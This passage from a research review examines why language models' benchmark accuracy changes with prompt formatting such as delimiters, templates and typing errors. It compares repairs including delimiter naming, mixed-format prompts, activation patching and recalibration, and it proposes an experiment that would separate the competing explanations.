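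Training on several templates at once also has a drawback, because their updates can conflict. For 57 percent of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed the value in opposite directions, and the conflict was greatest in the first layers. Sadrieh's remedy drops, for each parameter, the updates whose sign differs from the majority. In the two small models, it roughly halved the variation between templates on individual questions but did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst template.

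Sadrieh added a training objective that pulls together the hidden states of one question under different templates and pushes apart those of different questions. Applied to the last token of the prompt, it separated questions much more clearly but improved neither accuracy nor stability. If a format did harm mainly by moving the last token's state away from its usual place, the objective should have reduced the harm.

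Su and colleagues tried the equivalent for delimiters and concluded that it failed. They tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-3B on Tulu data. One kept the usual line break in the chat template, and the other had a randomly chosen delimiter in its place. These are the averages and spreads over the 30 delimiters, worked out from their full lists of scores:

| Benchmark | Average, usual tuning | Average, random delimiters | Spread, usual tuning | Spread, random delimiters |
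|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4 | 55.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.4 | 47.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Commonsense-QA | 73.9 | 72.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

After ordinary tuning on Tulu, the spread in accuracy across delimiters was only 1 to 2 points, so a training method that removes delimiter sensitivity would look about the same as one that does nothing. The spread grew on MMLU and shrank on the other two benchmarks, by amounts too small to interpret. Ordinary tuning may already have removed a large spread, which would support the training view.

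The experiment also changed the wrong delimiter. It replaced the line break inside the chat template with random characters, while the benchmarks vary the character between solved examples. Su and colleagues suspect that the method failed because the tuning data contained no solved examples. A fair test would start from a model with a large accuracy spread, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and tune it on few-shot prompts with varied delimiters.

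### Mixing formats within one prompt

A prompt can also expose the model to several formats without any training. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, wrote each of five solved examples in a different format and asked the model to rewrite each example in yet another. They call this Mixture of Formats. Using the grammar of Sclar and colleagues, they made ten ordinary and ten mixed prompts for each of 16 tasks. These are the lowest and highest accuracies for Llama-3-70B on the six tasks they list, in percent:

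| Task | Ordinary prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 280, kinds of stereotype | 81.1–86.0 | 88.0–90.0 |
| 317, stereotype detection | 13.9–22.9 | 71.2–79.5 |
| 1347, sentence similarity | 24.8–52.4 | 46.4–53.5 |
| 1612, whether one sentence follows from another | 62.4–83.9 | 78.7–85.1 |
| 1502, hate speech | 44.3–66.6 | 47.9–63.9 |
| 161, counting words with a given letter | 47.2–50.7 | 47.5–51.2 |

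The average spread over these tasks fell from about 15 points to about 7. The ordinary prompts did better on three other combinations of task and model, including one with Llama-3-70B, and Ngweta and colleagues don't know why.

A simple familiarity account predicts the opposite, that mixing formats should lower accuracy, because a prompt whose layout changes in every example must be rarer in training than a consistent one. Bai and colleagues did cut LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by about half when they changed the field markers from example to example. But they replaced the marker words themselves, while the mixed prompts vary mainly separators and casing.

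Averaging may explain some of the narrowing. If a mixed prompt's accuracy were the mean of the accuracies its five formats give separately, and the formats were drawn independently, the spread would shrink by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), which is close to the observed reduction. But averaging can't explain the results on tasks 280 and 317, where the worst mixed prompt beat the best ordinary one.

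The Task 317 results probably reflect scoring more than formats. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3-70B averaged 15.4 percent, while the older and much smaller Llama-2-13B averaged 56.4 percent. The larger model was probably giving answers in a form that didn't match the reference text, and something in the mixed prompt corrected this. It could have been the variety of formats or the instruction to rewrite the examples, but the experiment has no condition that separates the two.

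## How much of the accuracy swing each explanation accounts for

A mechanism can be real and still cause only a small part of the swing. To measure its part, a researcher needs a repair, meaning a change that removes the proposed cause and leaves the rest of the evaluation alone. The researcher measures the spread over a set of formats, applies the repair, and measures the spread again over the same formats. The explained share is

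$$\text{explained share}=1-\frac{\text{spread after repair}}{\text{spread before repair}}$$

If the spread shrinks from 40 points to 10, the share is 0.75. A share of 1 means all formats became equally accurate, and a negative share means the repair widened the spread.

### Reading the explained share

The share doesn't show whether accuracy improved. If a repair raises accuracy by 10 points under every format, the share is 0. If a repair damages the model so badly that it guesses under every format, the spread nearly vanishes and the share is close to 1. A high share is therefore useful evidence only if accuracy under the worst formats rose towards accuracy under the best ones.

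The shares of the accuracy swing that different repairs recover need not sum to 1. Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 3 in a good format, and a bad format introduces two faults that each lower the margin by 2. The margin falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. Fixing either fault raises the margin to 1 and corrects the answer, so if every question behaves this way, each repair has a share of 1 and the shares sum to 2. If each fault instead lowers the margin by 4, the margin falls to −5, and fixing one fault raises it only to −1. Each repair then has a share of 0, although fixing both faults would restore every answer.

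Noise also limits how much of the spread between formats a repair can remove. With commonsense-QA's roughly 1,200 questions, 30 independent scores near 80 percent would span almost 5 points even if the formats were equally good. When the observed spread is only 5 points, the share that a repair removes therefore means little.

### Naming the delimiter in the prompt

Su and colleagues made a repair of this kind by adding a line that told the model which character separates the examples, and they report the full lists of scores needed for the calculation. The last column uses the standard deviation over the 30 delimiters instead of the spread, because the spread depends on only two scores.

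| Model and benchmark | Spread before | Spread after | Explained share | Share by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense-QA | 29.1 | 46.4 | −0.59 | −0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, commonsense-QA | 40.0 | 17.9 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense-QA | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 18.3 | 17.5 | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 16.1 | 16.5 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
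| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 25.0 | 15.7 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

On MMLU, the line accounts for about a third of Qwen's spread and essentially none of either Llama model's. On commonsense-QA, it accounts for about half of the larger Llama's spread, though some of that may be because the line also announces the type of question. Noise could produce most of the spread behind Qwen's share of 0.58. The same problem is worse on ARC-Challenge, where Qwen's spread grew from 1.8 to 6.2 points, a share of −2.5, while its average accuracy rose by 3.4 points. The paper's summary of average gains has the MMLU rows in the wrong order and lists Qwen's gain of 14.2 points under Llama-3.1-8B.

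For the smaller Llama on commonsense-QA, adding the line raised average accuracy by 27.9 points, the largest gain in the study, but also widened the spread by 17.3 points. The percent sign and the underscore both gave about 24 percent accuracy without the line, but were 46 points apart with it.

The line naming the delimiter helps more with some characters than others. On MMLU, it raised Llama-3.1-70B from 66.3 to 76.6 percent with the question mark, but left it at 64.2 percent with the closing parenthesis, which was the worst delimiter with or without the line. The eight lowest scores with the line belong to the closing parenthesis, hyphen, colon, slash, equals sign, comma, period and greater-than sign. Most of these are common in exam questions and formulas, so even when the prompt names the hyphen as the delimiter, the model may be unable to distinguish the hyphens that end an example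 from the others. This is a guess from the pattern of scores, and the question mark fits it poorly because it is also common in questions.

### What the other figures are shares of

The studies behind the other explanations contain several numbers that look like explained shares. Most of them have something else in the denominator.

| Explanation | Repair or measurement | Figure | Share of what |
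|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Dictionary lookup, Su and colleagues | None | No repair, so no share |
| Attention | Steering attention to a key span, Zhang and colleagues | 0.61 | Gap between three wordings of an instruction |
| Stored information | Hiding template tokens from LLaMA-2-7B, Bai and colleagues | 0.46 | The model's accuracy (32.8 of 70.7 points) |
| Displaced state | How well formats separate in the last layer, Sclar and colleagues | 0.18 and 0.31 | Variation between tasks in the size of the spread |
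| Displaced state | Replacing the last token's state, Hu and colleagues | 0.81 (Qwen), 0.17 (Gemma) | Rewordings that had broken a correct answer |
| Answer preferences | Masking biased components, Zhou and colleagues | At least 0.50 to 0.85 | Variation across choices of examples, their order, and templates |
| Answer preferences | New cut-off for Qwen3-4B, Villuri and colleagues | 0.79 | Standard deviation across wordings, labels and option orders |
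| Training | More templates in training, Sadrieh | 0.62–0.64 on trained tasks, 0.28–0.30 on new ones | Gap between the best and worst template |
| Training | Mixing formats in one prompt, Ngweta and colleagues | 0.51 | Spread over ten prompts, averaged over six tasks |

The dictionary lookup experiment compared importance scores between two delimiters but did not repair anything, so there is no estimate of how much of the accuracy swing from changing the delimiter the attention explanation accounts for.

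The values 0.18 and 0.31 are the squares of the correlations 0.42 and 0.56, for prompts with one and five solved examples respectively. A squared correlation is the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from another removes. Here the variation is in the size of the spread from task to task, so the squared correlation doesn't measure how much of the spread on any one task would disappear if the hidden states were the same for all formats.

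The 0.81 that Hu and colleagues found for Qwen shows that late in the network the last token carries most of the damage, but it does not identify what caused the damage. The repair inserts the last token's state from the original question, and that state contains the effect of everything the model did with the earlier text. The figure also leaves out rewordings that improved the answer. In Qwen, the part of the displacement at right angles to the earlier one accounts for 87 percent of the difference in squared gain between failed and successful rewordings. The paper explicitly warns against reading this as the fraction of failures that this part causes, because it is a ratio of two averages that describe the states.

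The ranges that Zhou and colleagues state give lower bounds on the share of the accuracy variation removed. The share is above 0.50 if a variation of 8 points shrinks to less than 4, and above about 0.85 if the variation starts at 26 points. The templates in that test also changed the label words, so the share may be lower when only the separators change.

Only the mixed-format figure and the results on naming the delimiter come from changes to formatting alone, and the averaging effect described earlier would by itself give a share of about 0.55. The mixed-format result suggests that mixing formats is a useful way to stabilize a benchmark, but it does little to explain why accuracy differs between formats.

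### Information that is lost or only misread

The shares can't rank the explanations, so the remaining evidence comes from where their predictions differ. One difference is whether the model still has the information it needs to answer. If formatting only shifts answer preferences, the model's scores should still rank right answers above wrong ones once a constant offset is removed. If formatting misdirects attention or corrupts what the anchor tokens store, that ranking should get worse.

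Villuri and colleagues found both problems in their logic task. Most of Qwen3-4B's variation across prompts came from misreading the model's scores, which a new cut-off corrected, but in Qwen3-0.6B a plain format damaged the ranking itself.

For changes of delimiter, the question is open, although answering it would take little work. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 22 and 37 percent on commonsense-QA with 28 of the 30 delimiters. With five options, a model would score about 20 percent if it almost always chose the same letter or if it guessed at random. Recalibration would probably recover much of the accuracy in the first case but couldn't in the second. Su and colleagues' software computed a probability for every option, which would have been enough to tell the two cases apart, but the paper reports only accuracy.

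With the percent sign as the delimiter, the added sentence raised the same model's accuracy from 24.8 to 74.4 percent, so the damage isn't permanent. Changing the delimiter leaves every word of the question in place, so the information can only be lost inside the model, and the right context can prevent that. The result doesn't show where the loss happens, because the extra sentence can change attention, stored states and answer preferences all at once.

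### Faults in one place or in many

The explanations also differ on how localized the fault is. If attention or anchor tokens are responsible, repairing a few heads or positions should restore most answers, but if the formatting change shifts the whole state, no small repair should be enough.

Hu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this described here, though they reworded questions rather than changing their formatting. In 187 failed cases in Qwen3-32B, they moved the last token's state at layer 54 of 64 towards its value for the original question. Removing a quarter of the difference repaired 17.6 percent of the answers, removing half repaired 51.3 percent, and removing all of it repaired 80.7 percent. The share of repaired answers rose gradually, which fits a displacement better than an on/off switch.

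The direction of the edit mattered. On 72 failures, removing half of the difference repaired 51.4 percent of the answers, while random edits of the same length repaired 2.8 percent. Corrections of equal length towards the original question's state were also tested at each of six layers. They raised the answer margin by 0.02 at layer 40, 0.16 at layer 50, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56, so the model was most sensitive to correction in a narrow band of layers near the end.

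Information from the rest of the prompt reaches the last token in the late layers, so correcting that token's state there can fix a failure wherever the fault began. A successful correction therefore doesn't show where the fault began. In Gemma, replacing the last token's state at layer 38 of 60 repaired only 4 of 24 failures, probably because later layers kept reading from the other tokens, which still had the reworded question. The two models differ in design and were edited at different depths, so the comparison doesn't show that faults in Gemma are more widely spread.

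The evidence is thinner for formatting itself. Sandoval repaired the 9.8 versus 9.11 error at a single layer, which suggests a local fault, but the evidence comes from one pair of numbers. Liu and Chu found that patching one token left a sizable gap between prompts, which suggests the fault is spread over many positions, but most of their templates differ in wording.

### Causes and symptoms

A bad format changes many things inside a model, and some of those changes may have no effect on the answer. Ablation, probing and patching each rule out part of this worry. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked how much these tests establish together about the role of an attention head. The study separates four kinds of evidence:

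- Necessity: removing the head damages the behavior.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
- Repair: after removal, restoring the head's own output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the tasks were simple problems with arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The clearest case was clock arithmetic in Qwen, where removing five selected attention heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.9, compared with at most 0.5 on the other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage caused by removing that head. By the usual standards, the head would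 count as part of the circuit for clock arithmetic.

Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.2, but it rose by 1.3 when the source was also a subtraction prompt. The head's output was therefore carrying something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add. Across the three models, the paper lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens, none of which transferred a computation cleanly.

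These models may still have a reusable state for a computation despite the failure to transfer, because the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and only attention heads. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a state known to exist. A function vector raised Qwen's success from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, the method worked in one of three training runs, the only one that had formed a compact state.

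The study kept its templates fixed, so it isn't evidence about formatting, but research on formatting has the same gaps. The classifier that recognizes formats in the last layer shows that format can be decoded there. Hiding template tokens shows that they are necessary. The patches of Liu and Chu and of Sandoval show that formatting faults can be repaired. The equivalent of a transfer test would be to compute a correction from one question and apply it to others in the same bad format. If that worked, the format would have a consistent internal fault that researchers could study apart from any particular question. When Hu and colleagues tried something similar with rewordings, a correction usually worked only for the question it came from.

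A difference between formats inside an important head can also be harmless. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) copied activations in Llama-3.1-70B between open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions, which differ far more than prompts with different separators. The heads that drove the task stored it differently in each format, yet copying between formats still picked out some of the same heads as copying within a format. One of them, head 18 of layer 31, was always among the top five. Another group of heads stored the task in nearly the same way in every format, but the model's answers didn't seem to depend on them.

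This result weakens a common inference in the displacement view. If the states of the heads that matter usually vary between formats, finding a difference in a bad format isn't enough to show that the difference caused the low accuracy. Heads with stable states are also a poor guide to what makes a model robust, because they may have no influence on the answer.

### Restoring attention and content separately

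In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired two suspected causes of the accuracy loss from typing errors, first separately and then together. They tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two neighboring letters swapped in a tenth of the words. A typing error usually splits a word into rare fragments, which changes the content the model reads and draws attention weight onto those fragments.

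They ran each problem with and without the errors. For the attention repair, they took the scores that every head computes before the softmax in the clean run and imposed them on the run with errors. A word split into fragments takes up more positions than the original, so they had to match the positions first. If one clean token corresponds to K fragments, copying its score to all of them would multiply its total weight by about K. Subtracting log K from each copy prevents this, because

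$$K\cdot e^{\,s-\log K}=e^{s}$$

The repair lowered the share of attention on the damaged fragments from 0.121 to 0.089, compared with 0.079 in the clean run. Without the correction, the repair would have raised it to 0.145.

For the content repair, they replaced the embeddings of the fragments with those of the clean tokens. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each repair recovered, which is the explained share for a pair of prompts in which the clean one stays fixed:

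| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −0.59 | −0.27 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −1.64 | 0.21 | −0.50 |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse. In three of the four, restoring both recovered between 45 and 71 percent of the loss, more than the sum of the separate effects. In Gemma, each repair alone reduced accuracy, but together they recovered almost half of the loss. The combined results in the table show that attention was part of the problem, which a test of the attention repair alone would have missed.

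Zhu and colleagues explain the harm by noting that attention to the right tokens still retrieves the wrong content if those tokens are damaged. Their other results support the idea that attention on the fragments is partly a symptom. Accuracy fell more on GSM8K problems than on yes-or-no questions about a passage, although less attention moved to the fragments. In another test, they damaged either the sentences needed for the solution or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Attention moved to the fragments in both cases, but accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the needed sentences were damaged and by 2.5 points when the irrelevant one was.

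The estimates are rough because each uses 100 problems. For Qwen, the 95 percent interval for restoring both is wide (−3.00 to 0.18) because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise. The size of the gap also varies within the paper. Swapping letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 28 points in the main results but by only about 1 point in a control experiment with the same error rate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

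Typing errors also differ from formatting changes because they damage the words of the question, and the model then has to work out what those words meant. A new separator leaves the words intact, so restoring attention alone might well help. The result for typing errors is a reason to test both repairs together, but it doesn't predict how that test would turn out for a separator.

### An experiment on formatting itself

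An experiment that could divide the swing among the explanations would start with pairs of formats that differ in one character but have a large gap in accuracy. Su and colleagues report scores that suggest some pairs. On commonsense-QA, Llama-3.1-70B gets 74.9 percent with an exclamation mark between the examples and 35.0 percent with a question mark. Tokenizers usually treat the two marks alike, so the prompts should match token for token, which would avoid most of the alignment problem that typing errors create. Another possible pair is the exclamation mark and the dollar sign for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, where the gap is 25 points.

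The researcher would run the same questions in both formats and store the attention scores and hidden states. Four versions of the bad format would follow:

1. No repair.
2. The attention scores from the good format, with everything else unchanged.
3. The hidden states of the label words and template tokens from the good format, with the bad format's attention patterns held fixed.
4. Both repairs together.

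The third version has to hold attention fixed because heads compute their attention weights from the hidden states. Otherwise, new states would also change the attention, and the two causes would be mixed. It also matters which attention weights the researcher copies. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* replaced only the weights of the prompt's last token in a few named heads, which would test the final retrieval step. Copying the weights of all tokens would also cover the early layers, where a poor delimiter might attach a value to the wrong example.

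All four versions need to be scored twice, once with the raw label scores and once after recalibration. For a task with five options, recalibration would add a constant to each letter's logit, fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half. Both formats need recalibration, because correcting only the worse one would give it an unfair advantage. Measuring how well each format ranks the right answers, as d′ does for two classes, would show separately whether the format change lost information about the answer.

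The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Attention is redirected | Copying attention scores closes most of the gap |
| Label and template tokens store something different | Copying their states closes most of the gap, and copying the states of content tokens doesn't |
| The whole state is displaced | The gap closes gradually as the researcher copies more positions, and no small set is enough |
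| Answer preferences shift | Recalibration closes the gap without any internal change |
| The format was rare in training | Training on varied formats closes the gap, whichever internal repair works |

Three controls would guard against the errors described above. Random edits of the same size show whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Patching in states from a different question with the same answer, written in the good format, shows whether the patch only transfers the answer. Copying states from the bad format into the good one shows whether the states that repair an answer can also break one. The researcher should also choose the pair of formats and the layers on one half of the questions and compute the shares on the other half, since the largest gap among 30 delimiters is partly due to chance.

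With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy gap of 40 points, the standard error of the share of the gap attributed to an explanation would be roughly 0.05, small enough to tell a minor cause from a major one. With a gap of 5 points, the error would be several times larger and the experiment would be of little use. Repeating the experiment on several model families matters more than adding questions, because a format that is bad for one model is often good for another, and the reason may differ too.

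Researchers have carried out parts of this design for typing errors, persuasion, rewording and changes of answer label. Sandoval copied attention between two real formats, though with only a few pairs of numbers. The internal repairs require access to the model's weights, so they can't be applied to closed models such as GPT-4o. For those models, an evaluator can still read the replies to check the parser and count how often the model chooses each letter under each format.
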